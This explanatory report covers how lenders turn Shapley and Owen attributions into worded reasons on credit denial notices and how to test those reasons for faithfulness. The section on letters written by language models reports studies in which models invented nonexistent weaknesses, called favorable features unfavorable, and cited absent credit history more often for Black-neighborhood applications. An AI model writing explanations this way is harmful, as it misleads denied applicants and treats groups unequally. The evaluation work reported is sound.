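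## Turning attributions into worded reasons

An attribution method may give a lender hundreds of numbers, one for each feature, but a notice has room for only about four short reasons. The lender therefore groups related features into factors, each with one reason code, adds up the numbers within each factor, ranks the factors and lists the top four or five. It must then describe each listed factor in words that are true of this applicant.

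### From features to factors

FinRegLab gives the example of a declined applicant whose largest Shapley values are:

| Feature | Share | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Bank card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.2 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 30 days | 0.2 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Bank card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Retail card delinquencies, last 90 days | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
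| Utilization today | 0.1 | Utilization |
| Average utilization, last 6 months | 0.1 | Utilization |
| Total unsecured debt | 0.1 | Unsecured balances |
| Bankruptcies, last 5 years | 0.1 | Recent bankruptcies |

Without grouping, four versions of the same reason would fill the notice, and the applicant would not learn about the other problems. Grouping combines the delinquencies into one reason with a total of 0.7, which leaves room for utilization at 0.2 and for unsecured balances and bankruptcies at 0.1 each.

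The result depends on how finely the lender divides the factors. If bank cards and retail cards had separate codes, each code would total 0.35. Utilization would rank third, and balances and bankruptcies would tie for the last place in a four-reason notice.

FinRegLab suggests starting with how developers built the features when deciding which ones can share a reason code. For example, a model might use the average, maximum and minimum of a person's card balances, and all three could share the code "high credit card balances". Some lenders also look for correlated features, but correlation alone doesn't justify combining them. The lender also has to consider how much detail helps the applicant. Separate codes for delinquencies in the last 30, 90 and 120 days may all refer to one payment missed two weeks ago. However, a specific code such as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" is easier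 to check for errors than a general one, but it may lead some people to put their mortgage ahead of other debts that affect the score just as much.

A feature normally belongs to only one factor. The main exception is a field that uses a special value, such as 999, for missing information. An explanation tool that treats the special value as an ordinary number may attribute part of the score to an extreme value the applicant doesn't have. Lenders commonly turn it into a separate yes-or-no feature with its own reason.

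Grouping can also make the shares less arbitrary when features are correlated. The earlier models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ divide the same gap of 2 very differently between two features that are always equal. If both features belong to one factor, its total is 2 in all three models. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues study this problem at the card issuer Discover in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (2021). Their results imply that models that agree on all real records get the same factor shares if the factors are independent, the whole population is the reference, and the features in each factor always change together. Credit factors are rarely independent, so some arbitrariness remains.

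### Whether the shares can be added up

FinRegLab states that adding up the shares is valid because Shapley values "can be summed and retain their meaning". The factor totals do add up to the whole gap, but a factor's total can differ from the Shapley value the factor would get if it were treated as a single player, with all its features changing together.

Suppose the score is x₁x₂x₃, all three features change from 0 to 1, and the first two belong to the same factor. The score rises only when the last remaining feature changes. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 and the factor's sum is 2/3. If the first two features always change together, the only players are the factor and x₃. Each is last in half the orders, so the factor gets 1/2.

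Adding up the Shapley values of related features can produce different reasons in a notice than treating those features as a single player. Suppose a model adds 3 to the log-odds only if an applicant has late payments on a bank card, late payments on a retail card and high utilization, and adds 1.2 for a bankruptcy regardless. For an applicant with all four, the first three features get 1 each. Adding the two late-payment values gives delinquency 2 and leaves utilization with 1, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and the bankruptcy. If delinquency is a single player, it and utilization get 1.5 each, and the notice lists those two and omits the bankruptcy.

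Suppose m features from g factors produce a joint effect, and k of those features belong to one factor. Adding up the features' shares gives that factor k/m of the joint effect, while treating each factor as one player gives it 1/g. The two calculations always agree on individual effects and on joint effects of pairs of features, so a lender whose boosted trees have at most two splits per path can safely add up baseline Shapley values. For a related measure of importance, *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) also traces the discrepancy to higher-order interactions between groups.

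With the conditional version of Shapley values, correlation between factors can also cause a discrepancy. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove that the two calculations agree if the factors are independent and the score is a sum of separate parts, one for each factor. In their simulations of linear models, the discrepancy grew as the features became more correlated. They also report a large discrepancy for a model with curved pairwise terms, even when all the features were independent. That discrepancy must come from how they estimated the values, because both calculations by definition divide a pair's effect in the same way.

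The discrepancy was small in the one real calculation that allows a comparison. For the riskier applicant in the Wells Fargo case study, the separate shares of the three delinquency measures add up to 4.54, while the share for delinquency as a group was 4.48. Delinquency was the top reason by a wide margin either way.

Research on paying people for data shows why the number of players matters. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) uses the same product game, with two contributors whose data are valuable only together. If one contributor registers under two names, their total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls it a "shell company attack" when an owner splits a group of data into smaller ones to increase its total value. Similarly, a developer who replaces one delinquency measure with two that matter only together can raise delinquency's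 total without changing anyone's score. Treating each factor as one player prevents this, but the total then depends on how the lender defines its factors.

Treating each factor as one player seems better for a notice, because the notice names factors and not individual fields. But the lender then has to group its features into factors before calculating the shares, whereas if it sums the shares of individual features, it can regroup them at any time.

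### Owen values

Owen values give each feature its own share of the credit, and the shares within a factor add up to what the factor would get as a single player. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes them as dividing credit first among groups and then within each group. The calculation averages only over orders in which each factor's features change consecutively.

In the example of x₁x₂x₃, this excludes the two orders in which x₃ changes between x₁ and x₂. In the remaining four orders, x₃ changes last twice, and x₁ and x₂ each change last once.

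| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Factor total | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, added up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Factor as one player | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For a feature i in a factor with s features, and m factors in all, the Owen value is

Σ Σ [r! (m − r − 1)! / m!] × [t! (s − t − 1)! / s!] × [v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)]

The first sum runs over all sets of other factors, where r is the number of factors in the set and Q contains all their features. The second runs over all sets T of other features in the same factor, where t is the size of T. The two fractions are Shapley weights, one for the order of factors and one for the order of features within the factor.

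This also requires much less computation. With 50 features in five factors of ten, computing the Owen values for one factor means scoring 16,384 hybrid records per reference, compared with about 10¹⁵ for ordinary Shapley values.

Other rules also preserve the factor totals, but some are unsuitable for naming a field. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the two-step Shapley value, which first divides the factor's contribution on its own among its features, then splits the rest of the factor's total equally among them. This can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Suppose the score is x₁x₃, and the unused feature x₂ is in the same factor as x₁. The factor gets 1/2, all of it from the equal split, so x₂ gets 1/4, whereas its Owen value is zero.

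Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, note that SHAP software now includes Owen values, but that how well they work depends critically on how the user groups the features. Lenders should therefore group features to match their reason codes.

### When a factor hides the field at fault

A lender sometimes can't tell from a factor's share which reason to write. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a positive share for revolving credit could reflect high utilization, a high balance or a low limit. Owen values would divide the share among these fields, but computing them means changing one field at a time within the factor, which would create records whose fields contradict each other.

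A lender can avoid this by changing only the balance and the limit and recalculating utilization each time. The earlier applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit, and the reference owes $2,000 on a $20,000 limit. With the reference's balance, the applicant's utilization would be 20 percent instead of 90. With the reference's limit, it would be 45 percent. If utilization contributes 2.5u² to the log-odds, the applicant's contribution is 2 higher than the reference's, and baseline Shapley attributes 1.20 of that difference to the balance and 0.80 to the limit. The notice could then cite utilization and add that the high balance was the larger cause.

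Shares can also cancel within a factor. Suppose an applicant's current utilization contributes 0.9 and their six-month average contributes −0.8. The total for utilization is only 0.1, so it may not appear in the list of reasons. If the current figure is a reporting error, the applicant then has no reason to look for it. A lender should therefore check factors whose total is much smaller than their individual shares. Some cancellation is harmless, since a model can give large opposite weights to two features that measure nearly the same thing.

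Very broad factors can also defeat the purpose of the notice. Jullum and colleagues explain car insurance predictions with three groups of features, one of which, "Personal Information", includes income, distance to work, gender, marital status and single parenthood. As a reason for denying credit, "Personal Information" would be too vague, and it could hide the illegal use of sex or marital status. The researchers warn that grouping can disguise the contributions of individual features.

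### Saying whether a value was too high or too low

Lenders don't have to state a direction, but "utilization too high" is more helpful than "utilization". However, if a model predicts the lowest risk at moderate utilization, "too high" would be false for an applicant whose utilization was too low.

If risk follows a single curve that falls and then rises as a feature increases, comparing the applicant with the reference correctly shows whether the applicant's value is too low or too high. For example, an applicant with lower utilization than the reference but higher risk from that feature must be on the falling part of the curve, so the reason is "utilization too low".

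Interactions can make this comparison misleading. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated credit records, the effect of a small increase in utilization on the log-odds is

2.6 − 3.4τ + 2u + D

where u is utilization, τ is close to 1 for a young file and close to 0 for an old one, and D is 1 if any account has been at least 60 days overdue and 0 otherwise. For an old file, higher utilization always raises risk. For a file less than about 39 months old with no such delinquency, it lowers risk at first, up to as much as 40 percent utilization for the youngest files. With a serious delinquency, higher utilization raises risk whatever the age of the file.

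Suppose an applicant has a one-year-old file, 30 percent utilization and a bankruptcy, while the reference has a ten-year-old file, 10 percent utilization and no bankruptcy. Neither has a delinquency. As before, going from 10 to 30 percent utilization adds 0.60 to the log-odds with the old file and subtracts 0.07 with the young one. Baseline Shapley averages these effects, giving utilization a positive share of about 0.26. Because the applicant's utilization is also higher than the reference's, a simple rule would produce "utilization too high". But lowering this applicant's utilization to 10 percent would slightly raise the predicted risk. Before stating a direction, a lender should therefore also change the feature in the applicant's own record and check which way the score moves.

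FinRegLab describes several ways to deal with direction:

- **Split the variable.** One feature could measure how far utilization is below 30 percent and another how far it is above. Each can then have its own reason code.
- **Use direction-specific codes.** The model keeps one feature, but the lender chooses between wordings such as "too few credit lines" and "too many credit lines". This requires careful checks that each applicant gets the right version.
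- **Constrain the model.** A monotonic constraint fixes the direction in advance, but it can reduce accuracy if both low and high values really are risky.
- **Leave the direction out.** This is always accurate if the factor itself is, but applicants may assume the usual direction, as with the earlier 24-year credit history.

A reason based on two amounts can also be ambiguous. If the debt-to-income ratio was a principal reason, FinRegLab suggests telling the applicant whether high debt or low income mattered more. The two figures often come from different sources, so this also tells the applicant which one to check. Some lenders avoid the ambiguity by using debt and income as separate features.

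### Letters written by language models

Large language models can turn SHAP values into a letter that is easier to read than a list of codes. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested how accurate such letters are. They trained random forests on four datasets, including German credit applications, and left protected traits such as sex and age out of the models. They then selected 100 people with unfavorable predictions from each dataset. Five language models wrote a letter to each person based on the person's record, the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values, and typical values for accepted people.

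A sixth language model then extracted the statements in each letter so that the researchers could compare them with the actual SHAP results. In a manual check of 100 letters, it had extracted everything correctly from 94. The table shows how often the letters were right on the German credit data when they had access to protected traits:

| Language model | Feature values | Direction of effect | Order of importance |
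|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Most mistakes about direction sounded reasonable. Across all four datasets, 86 percent of them presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavorable decision. For example, the German credit model treated having no checking account as favorable, but GPT-4o mini always presented it as unfavorable. GPT-4o mini also made this mistake every time with two other favorable values that sound bad.

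The task itself causes part of the problem, because the three largest SHAP values can include features that helped the applicant. For a third of the people in a dataset on student performance, all three did, and some language models then generated a nonexistent weakness as a reason for the decision. A US lender needs to explain only the factors that counted against the applicant, so it could avoid many of these errors by leaving the favorable features out of the prompt. The strongest models available in late 2026 would probably also make fewer errors than these five.

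Errors of this kind can affect some groups more than others, even if the language model has no information about a person's group. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the most important feature whether or not it was. It was the most important feature for 57 percent of the men but only 38 percent of the women, so its letters identified the top feature correctly for 90 percent of men and 65 percent of women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy.

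Protected traits also influenced what the letters covered and how they sounded. When GPT-4o mini's prompt described older credit applicants as 25 years old, its letters became slightly more negative. On the law school data, 38 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters to non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12 percent of its letters to white applicants. The letters had a 250-word limit, and those with the statement covered fewer details of the applicant's record.

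Removing protected traits from the prompt eliminated most differences in content and tone, but not the differences in accuracy. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 without access to protected traits showed no significant differences between groups. However, the study had 100 people per dataset, so it could have missed smaller differences.

The risk is greater when a language model both makes the decision and chooses the reasons, because there are no SHAP values to compare the reasons with. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested this with mortgage applications that were identical except for the neighborhood. One model, Llama-Open-Finance-8B, often cited credit history although the applications contained no credit information. Among Georgia applications that it denied in both versions, it cited credit history for 52.6 percent of the Black-neighborhood versions and 45.9 percent of the white-neighborhood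 versions.

A lender can write one clear sentence for each reason code, have staff check it, and reuse it whenever that code applies. A notice with four reasons then doesn't have to be written from scratch for each applicant. A language model could help draft the sentences, and any mistake in them would be easier to find than one in a single applicant's letter.

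## Testing whether the stated reasons match the model

A lender can run its model on any record, but it has no ready-made set of correct reasons to compare with the stated ones. For a scorecard, it can use the shortfalls in points once it has chosen a comparison group. For a model with interactions, the correct reasons also depend on how the lender divides the joint effects, and the model doesn't determine that division. Even Sudjianto and Burakov, who wrote the formula for default in their simulation, had to choose references and a division rule before they could work out anyone's true top reason.

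A lender can still catch some errors with certainty. If it groups its features into six factors, it can score all 64 combinations of a declined applicant's values and a reference record's values, calculate the baseline Shapley values directly, and compare them with the software's output. A mismatch means the software has a bug or uses a different reference, output scale or way of filling in missing features. This check shows whether the lender calculated the intended Shapley values, but not whether those values identify the principal reasons.

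Lenders and researchers check an explanation by testing what should happen if it is right. For example, if credit utilization was a principal reason for a denial, improving the applicant's utilization should lower the predicted risk more than improving a factor the notice left out.

### The perturbation test

FinRegLab's 2026 framework describes a test of this kind for lenders that group features into reason codes:

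1. Score a sample of applicants, generate their reasons, and keep the applicants whom the model would decline.
2. For each declined applicant, take one stated reason and pick a random applicant from among the best in the sample.
3. Replace all the values behind that reason with the good applicant's values, and leave the rest of the record alone.
4. Score the altered record and explain it again. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop in rank.
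5. Repeat this with other good applicants and record the average improvement with a confidence interval.
6. Do the same for reasons that ranked too low to appear on the notice. Their average improvements should be smaller.

FinRegLab illustrates the test with the applicant whose four card delinquency features had a combined share of 0.7. The lender replaces those four features with the values of someone who has no delinquencies. The predicted risk falls, the delinquency share drops to zero, and utilization becomes the first reason, so delinquency passes the test.

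The same example shows signs of an interaction. The share for utilization rises from 0.20 to 0.23, for unsecured balances from 0.10 to 0.12, and for bankruptcies from 0.10 to 0.11, although the lender changed none of those fields. In an additive model, these shares would have stayed the same. In this illustration, the applicant's other problems therefore count for more when there are no delinquencies.

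Taking all the values behind a reason from one real person keeps related fields, such as debt, income and the ratio between them, consistent with each other. But fields behind different reasons can be related too, and a high risk may show up in several of them at once. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test therefore doesn't provide a perfect ground truth.

Step 4 is easy to pass because the best applicants do better than a declined applicant on almost every factor. Replacing nearly any factor therefore lowers the predicted risk, even if that factor hardly mattered. The comparison with lower-ranked reasons in step 6 is much harder to pass.

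Step 6 can also fail a correct explanation if the good applicants differ too much from the references the lender used to choose its reasons. In the earlier scorecard, file age ranked last against the passing average but first against the maximum, so a two-reason notice based on the passing average would leave it out. If the test used people with maximum points, replacing file age would improve the score the most, and the notice would fail even though its reasons came straight from the table of points. A lender can avoid this by taking the replacement values from the same group it uses as references.

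### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

FinRegLab adapted the test from its research with Stanford economists. That research, reported in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), evaluated commercial and open-source explanation tools on real credit bureau data. In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB reminded lenders to validate the accuracy of such tools but did not specify how.

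The researchers used records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. They trained a logistic regression and a simple neural network on a few features, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network on 652 features. They then drew 3,000 applicants for whom the XGBoost model predicted a default risk above 10 percent, and treated them as rejected.

Five companies each named four features as the main drivers of each applicant's rejection. The researchers added four sets of answers from open-source software. Six of the nine sets came from SHAP and three from LIME.

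The researchers tested the stated reasons in two ways. For the nearest neighbor test, they looked for another applicant with very similar values on the four named features. If those features account for the rejection, the model should usually reject the neighbor too. For the perturbation test, they changed the four features and recorded the change in the predicted probability of default. They repeated both tests with randomly chosen features for comparison.

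| Model | Source of the four features | Neighbors accepted | Average change in default probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 point |
| Complex | Random choice | 33% | 0 |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | −7 points |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points |
| Logistic regression | Random choice | 27% | +1 point |

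On the complex models, the four SHAP tools that picked the features with the largest positive values did well on both tests. Those features also lowered the predicted risk more than the features most closely correlated with them did. LIME was only slightly better than random choice on the neighbor test and beat random choice only about half the time on the perturbation test.

Two of the SHAP tools ranked features by absolute size, which ignores whether a feature counted for or against the applicant. On the complex models, one of these tools had 24 percent of neighbors accepted, compared with at most 6 percent for the tools that used positive values. This is an easy mistake to make, but it is simple to fix by listing only the factors that counted against the applicant, as a notice should.

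The same mistake explains some of LIME's poor results, because two of the three LIME tools also ranked by absolute size. It can't explain all of them, because the third tool kept the signs and also did poorly. The best result from any of the three was 20 percent of neighbors accepted.

Even for the best tools, the perturbations changed predictions by an average of only about 17 percent of the standard deviation of predictions among the 3,000 applicants. Blattner and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of features, since changing four of 652 can rarely change a prediction much. Their main procedure also made as many changes as possible, including unfavorable ones, but a version without unfavorable changes gave similar results.

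Neither test is enough alone. A feature that the model ignores can do well on the neighbor test if it is closely correlated with one that the model uses, because people with similar values for the ignored feature will tend to get similar decisions. The perturbation test would expose this, since changing an ignored feature has no effect. But the perturbation test can miss a real reason for a decision if many overlapping features capture it, because changing one of them leaves the others in place.

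In the logistic regression results, SHAP did better than LIME on the neighbor test but worse on the perturbation test, so the choice of test can determine which method looks better. A lender that ran only one of these tests would have favored the tool that did worse on the other.

The study has other limits. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so nobody could translate the four features into reason codes. The models were also less refined than lenders' own, and the companies may have changed their tools since.

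### What has changed since the study

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concluded from these results that some tools gave reliable information about a model, but no tool was best at every task. It also reported that lenders, advocates and researchers still disagreed about whether this information was good enough to replace what a traditional model provides.

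According to FinRegLab, lenders had moved further toward Shapley methods by 2026. The new framework still perturbs the inputs but changes all the features behind a reason together, which is closer to what a notice states. It also tests whether changing the features behind an omitted reason would have improved the score more. The 2023 study compared the named features with random and correlated ones, so a tool could pass without finding the most important features.

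Under the framework, some variation between good tools is normal because different samples, references and technical settings can produce slightly different reasons, and the effect of one problem may be spread over many similar features. FinRegLab does not report new results for the revised test, so the 2023 figures remain the main public evidence on how commercial tools perform in lending.

### How interactions affect the test

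Replacing one factor at a time removes all of any positive joint effect involving it, while baseline Shapley credits the factor with only a share of that effect. An exact Shapley calculation can therefore fail the perturbation test.

The applicant with a short history and high utilization has log-odds 4 above the reference. Adding a delinquency always raises the log-odds by 2.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley share | Drop when replaced alone |
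|---|---|---|
| High utilization | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| Delinquency | 2 | 2 |
| Short history | 1.75 | 3 |

A notice with two reasons would list utilization and delinquency. But replacing the short history lowers the log-odds by 3, while replacing the delinquency lowers them by only 2, so the notice fails step 6. It fails because the test and the explanation divide the joint effect of 2.5 differently, not because of a software error.

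The test errs in the other direction when either of two factors is enough for a penalty. If two serious delinquencies have separate reason codes, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place, so both reasons appear false. If both delinquencies belong to one factor, the lender replaces them together, which removes the penalty and avoids the error.

If a lender changed the test to match the Shapley calculation, it could find programming errors, but no result could count against the Shapley ranking itself. The lender would replace the factors one at a time in random order, repeat this for many orders, and average the drops for each factor. This average is the Shapley value, so the lender would be repeating the calculation it wanted to test.

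Testing the stated reasons together is more informative than testing each one alone. Replacing both stated reasons, utilization and delinquency, lowers the log-odds by 5.5 out of 6. Replacing history and delinquency lowers them by 5, and replacing history and utilization lowers them by 4. The stated reasons are therefore the best pair, even though one of them failed when tested alone. If a notice gives four reasons chosen from ten factors, there are only 210 possible notices, so a lender can compare them all.

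The Shapley ranking does not always pass this version of the test. In Shanklin and colleagues' example with a joint effect of 4, the two stated reasons lower the log-odds by less than another pair would. Such a failure raises a real question about which reasons to state, whereas when a single reason fails, the result may only reflect how the test handles joint effects.

### What a faithfulness measure consists of

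Researchers have proposed many numerical measures of faithfulness, and these can disagree about the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues propose a common way to describe them. On their account, a measure has three parts:

- **Comparisons.** Which altered records does the evaluator score?
- **An assessment rule.** What change in the score counts in favor of the explanation?
- **An aggregation rule.** How does the evaluator combine the results into one number, for example by averaging them?

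They describe eight published measures in this way. Three of them show the main differences.

**Infidelity** measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score. If x is the applicant's record, I is a change to it, s is the score and φ is the list of attributions, then

infidelity = average over I of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

When the features are yes-or-no and the reference has none of them, φ·I is the sum of the attributions of the features the evaluator removes. Lower values are better.

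**Sufficiency** keeps only the features that the explanation names:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(record with only the named features)

A low value is better, because it means that the named features produce most of the score by themselves.

**Comprehensiveness** removes the named features and keeps the rest:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(record without the named features)

A high value is better, because it means that the score depends heavily on the named features.

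Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from research on text, where an evaluator can delete words. An evaluator can't delete utilization from a credit record and has to replace it with a reference value. The perturbation test measures comprehensiveness for one reason at a time. The nearest neighbor test resembles sufficiency because it keeps the named features and lets the others vary.

### Two measures that reverse the ranking

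The measures can conflict for the applicant with a short history, high utilization and a delinquency. Suppose a notice may name only one reason, and the evaluator has to compare "high utilization" with "delinquency".

| Reason | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| High utilization | 3.5 | 5 |
| Delinquency | 2 | 4 |

Removing the high utilization lowers the log-odds by 3.5, so high utilization is the better reason as measured by comprehensiveness. But adding only high utilization to the reference raises its log-odds by just 1, which leaves 5 of the gap of 6 unexplained. Adding only a delinquency raises them by 2 and leaves 4 unexplained, so delinquency is the better reason as measured by sufficiency.

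A measure can reverse its ranking of two explanations when evaluators change which factors they remove together. For history, utilization and delinquency, the Shapley shares are 1.75, 2.25 and 2, and the single-factor drops are 3, 3.5 and 2. If the evaluator removes one factor at a time, the infidelity is 1.04 for the Shapley shares and zero for the single-factor drops. If the evaluator always removes all three, the infidelity is zero for the Shapley shares, because they add up to the gap, and 6.25 for the single-factor drops.

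These conflicts come from the interaction. In an additive model with a fixed reference, removing the named factors lowers the score by the sum of their contributions, and keeping only those factors leaves the rest of the gap unexplained, so the notice with the largest sum is best on both measures. The true contributions also have zero infidelity whichever factors the evaluator removes. Two tests of an additive model can still give conflicting results if they use different replacement values, which may be why SHAP and LIME swapped ranks on the logistic regression.

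Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four yes-or-no features and a score that never falls when a feature is added. The record has all four features and a score of 20, and each explanation names the two features with its largest attributions.

| Attributions to the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
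|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different list scores best on each measure. The first list has zero infidelity because it matches the drop in score from removing each feature individually. But it does worst on sufficiency, because its top two features by themselves produce a score of only 1 out of 20.

### Choosing a measure for adverse action notices

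Shanklin and colleagues argue that looking for the measure with the smallest error misunderstands why the measures disagree. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of features could mean either that the score depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim and sufficiency tests the second, so the two measures can give different results for the same list without either being wrong.

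A lender therefore has to decide what the reasons in its notices mean before it can choose a test. Shanklin and colleagues find that the rules and purposes of the notices help a lender choose a reference but don't determine how to treat joint effects.

They also show that testing risks being circular. They prove that ranking notices by baseline Shapley shares gives the same order as ranking them by a particular faithfulness measure. This measure is calculated by removing random groups of factors, weighted as in KernelSHAP, and correlating the drop in the score with the fraction of the named factors in the group. A lender that used Shapley values to pick its reasons and this measure to check them would always get the best possible result.

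There is a strong case for using comprehensiveness as one of the tests of a notice, because an applicant needs to know where an error in the record would matter most. But when either of two factors is enough for the penalty, naming just one earns no credit on comprehensiveness, though it does on sufficiency. Reporting both measures would show a lender which denials depend on how it treats interactions. If a notice scores well on both, the choice between them matters little for that applicant.

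Shanklin and colleagues' examples prove that the conflict can occur, but they do not measure how often it does in practice. A lender would need to compare the measures on its own denials to find out how many of its notices are affected.

### When explanation methods disagree

The usual name for this subject, the "disagreement problem", comes from a 2022 paper by Krishna and colleagues. According to Thackshanaramana, they applied LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods to the same trained model, got substantially different attributions, and found that practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the differences.

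Interactions are one source of disagreement between methods, as the proof by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues showed. Others include different references, different ways of filling in correlated features, and sampling error. A lender can remove some of these by giving every method the same references and output scale. Any large disagreement that then remains between exact methods is a useful sign that interactions matter for that applicant.

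Blattner and colleagues measured how often tools named the same features. For the logistic regression, many pairs of tools agreed on at least two of the four features. For the complex models, the SHAP tools had only about 1.3 features in common. The tools that did badly on the fidelity tests agreed with almost no other tool, including the others that did badly.

Much of the disagreement among the good tools disappeared when the researchers combined similar features. For example, one tool might select the change in all outstanding balances and another the change in retail card balances, but an applicant would probably receive the same reason code for both. Comparing tools feature by feature therefore exaggerates how much their notices would differ.

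Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, though. A tool that gave every applicant the same four reasons would be consistent, and two tools that ranked features by the absolute size of their contributions could agree on a factor that had helped the applicant.

### When the same kind of model is trained again

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested whether SHAP results remain stable when a model is retrained. They derived 79 features from data on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan and trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different random seeds. The models performed about equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781.

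For each model, researchers added up the absolute SHAP values of each feature over all accounts and ranked the features by the totals. How consistently a feature ranked across the models depended on its importance.

To summarize the agreement, they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models rank the features identically and 0 if there is no agreement. With m models and n features,

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

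where S adds up the squared differences between each feature's total of ranks and the average total.

This statistic can hide changes that matter for a notice. Suppose all 100 models rank the 79 features identically, except that half swap the fourth and fifth. A notice with four reasons would have a different fourth reason in half the models, but W would still be 0.99999. The rankings also describe all accounts together, so they can't show how often one person's reasons changed. A lender that retrains its model should compare the actual notices for the same declined applicants before and after.

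### When accurate models give different reasons

In a March 2026 study comparing different kinds of models, Thackshanaramana trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets with three random seeds, and kept the 68 percent of test records on which all five models gave the same yes-or-no prediction. The average rank correlation of SHAP values was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. On 20 of the datasets, 77 percent of all pairs differed on at least one of the top three features.

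A second comparison added neural networks:

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Pairs with a correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree-based and neural network | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The reasons for two neural networks' predictions differed almost as much as those for models of different kinds. Thackshanaramana suspects the cause is the random starting point and order of training, which can lead two networks to make similar predictions in different ways. A lender that regularly retrains a network may therefore give different reasons even if its decisions hardly change.

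The study probably overstates the gap between trees and linear models. The logistic regression averaged 79 percent accuracy, versus about 82 percent for the others. Thackshanaramana also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and the two may fill in missing features differently. When Thackshanaramana used LIME to explain all the models on five of the datasets, the gap in average correlation shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximation making all models look more alike, but the mix of SHAP programs could also have contributed.

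One experiment was supposed to rule out retraining as a cause of differences between explanations. Two XGBoost models trained with different seeds had perfectly matching explanations on each of 20 datasets, while the explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of only 0.37. But XGBoost makes no random choices under its default settings, so the two seeds probably produced identical models. If so, the perfect match is not evidence that the explanations would stay stable if the training data or settings changed.

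Careful grouping and fixed references can greatly reduce the problem. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, switching to another boosted-tree program rarely changed the top reason.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, which is the average correlation between the explanations from several accurate models for the same person. A fifth model agreed 89 percent of the time when the score for four models was above 0.7, but only 34 percent of the time when it was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana suggests treating no single model's explanation as definitive when the score is low, and sending those cases to a human reviewer.

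This would be a poor rule for adverse action notices. A lender must give the reasons for the decision it made, even if another model would have produced different ones. A low score could still be a useful warning during development that the choice of model will strongly affect the reasons applicants are given.

### Which inconsistencies should cause concern

Suppose two lenders decline the same person, one citing utilization and the other citing recent inquiries. If the first lender's model adds 2 to the log-odds for utilization and 1 for inquiries, and the second lender's model does the reverse, both top reasons are correct, and the applicant has learned about two problems. Regulation B requires each lender to give reasons that describe the factors it scored, so neither notice is evidence against the other.

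If a lender's tool cites inquiries as a reason for a decision but the lender's model gives them no weight, the notice is wrong, even if inquiries do predict default and another lender's model relies on them. To detect this error, a regulator has to alter records and rescore them with the model that made the decision. Comparing notices from different lenders won't reveal it.

The regulator should also worry if the same model, record and settings produce different reasons on different days. Exact TreeSHAP produces the same values every time if the references are fixed, but LIME and KernelSHAP use random samples, and a lender may also draw new references for each run. If a reason appears or disappears when the random seed changes, the lender needs larger samples or should treat the reasons as tied.

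Reasons that change after retraining are harder to judge. The notices sent before and after retraining may both be faithful to the model in use at the time, but an applicant who paid down a card because of the first may reasonably feel misled by the second. Frequent changes make the notices less useful for educating applicants, even if every notice meets the accuracy requirement.

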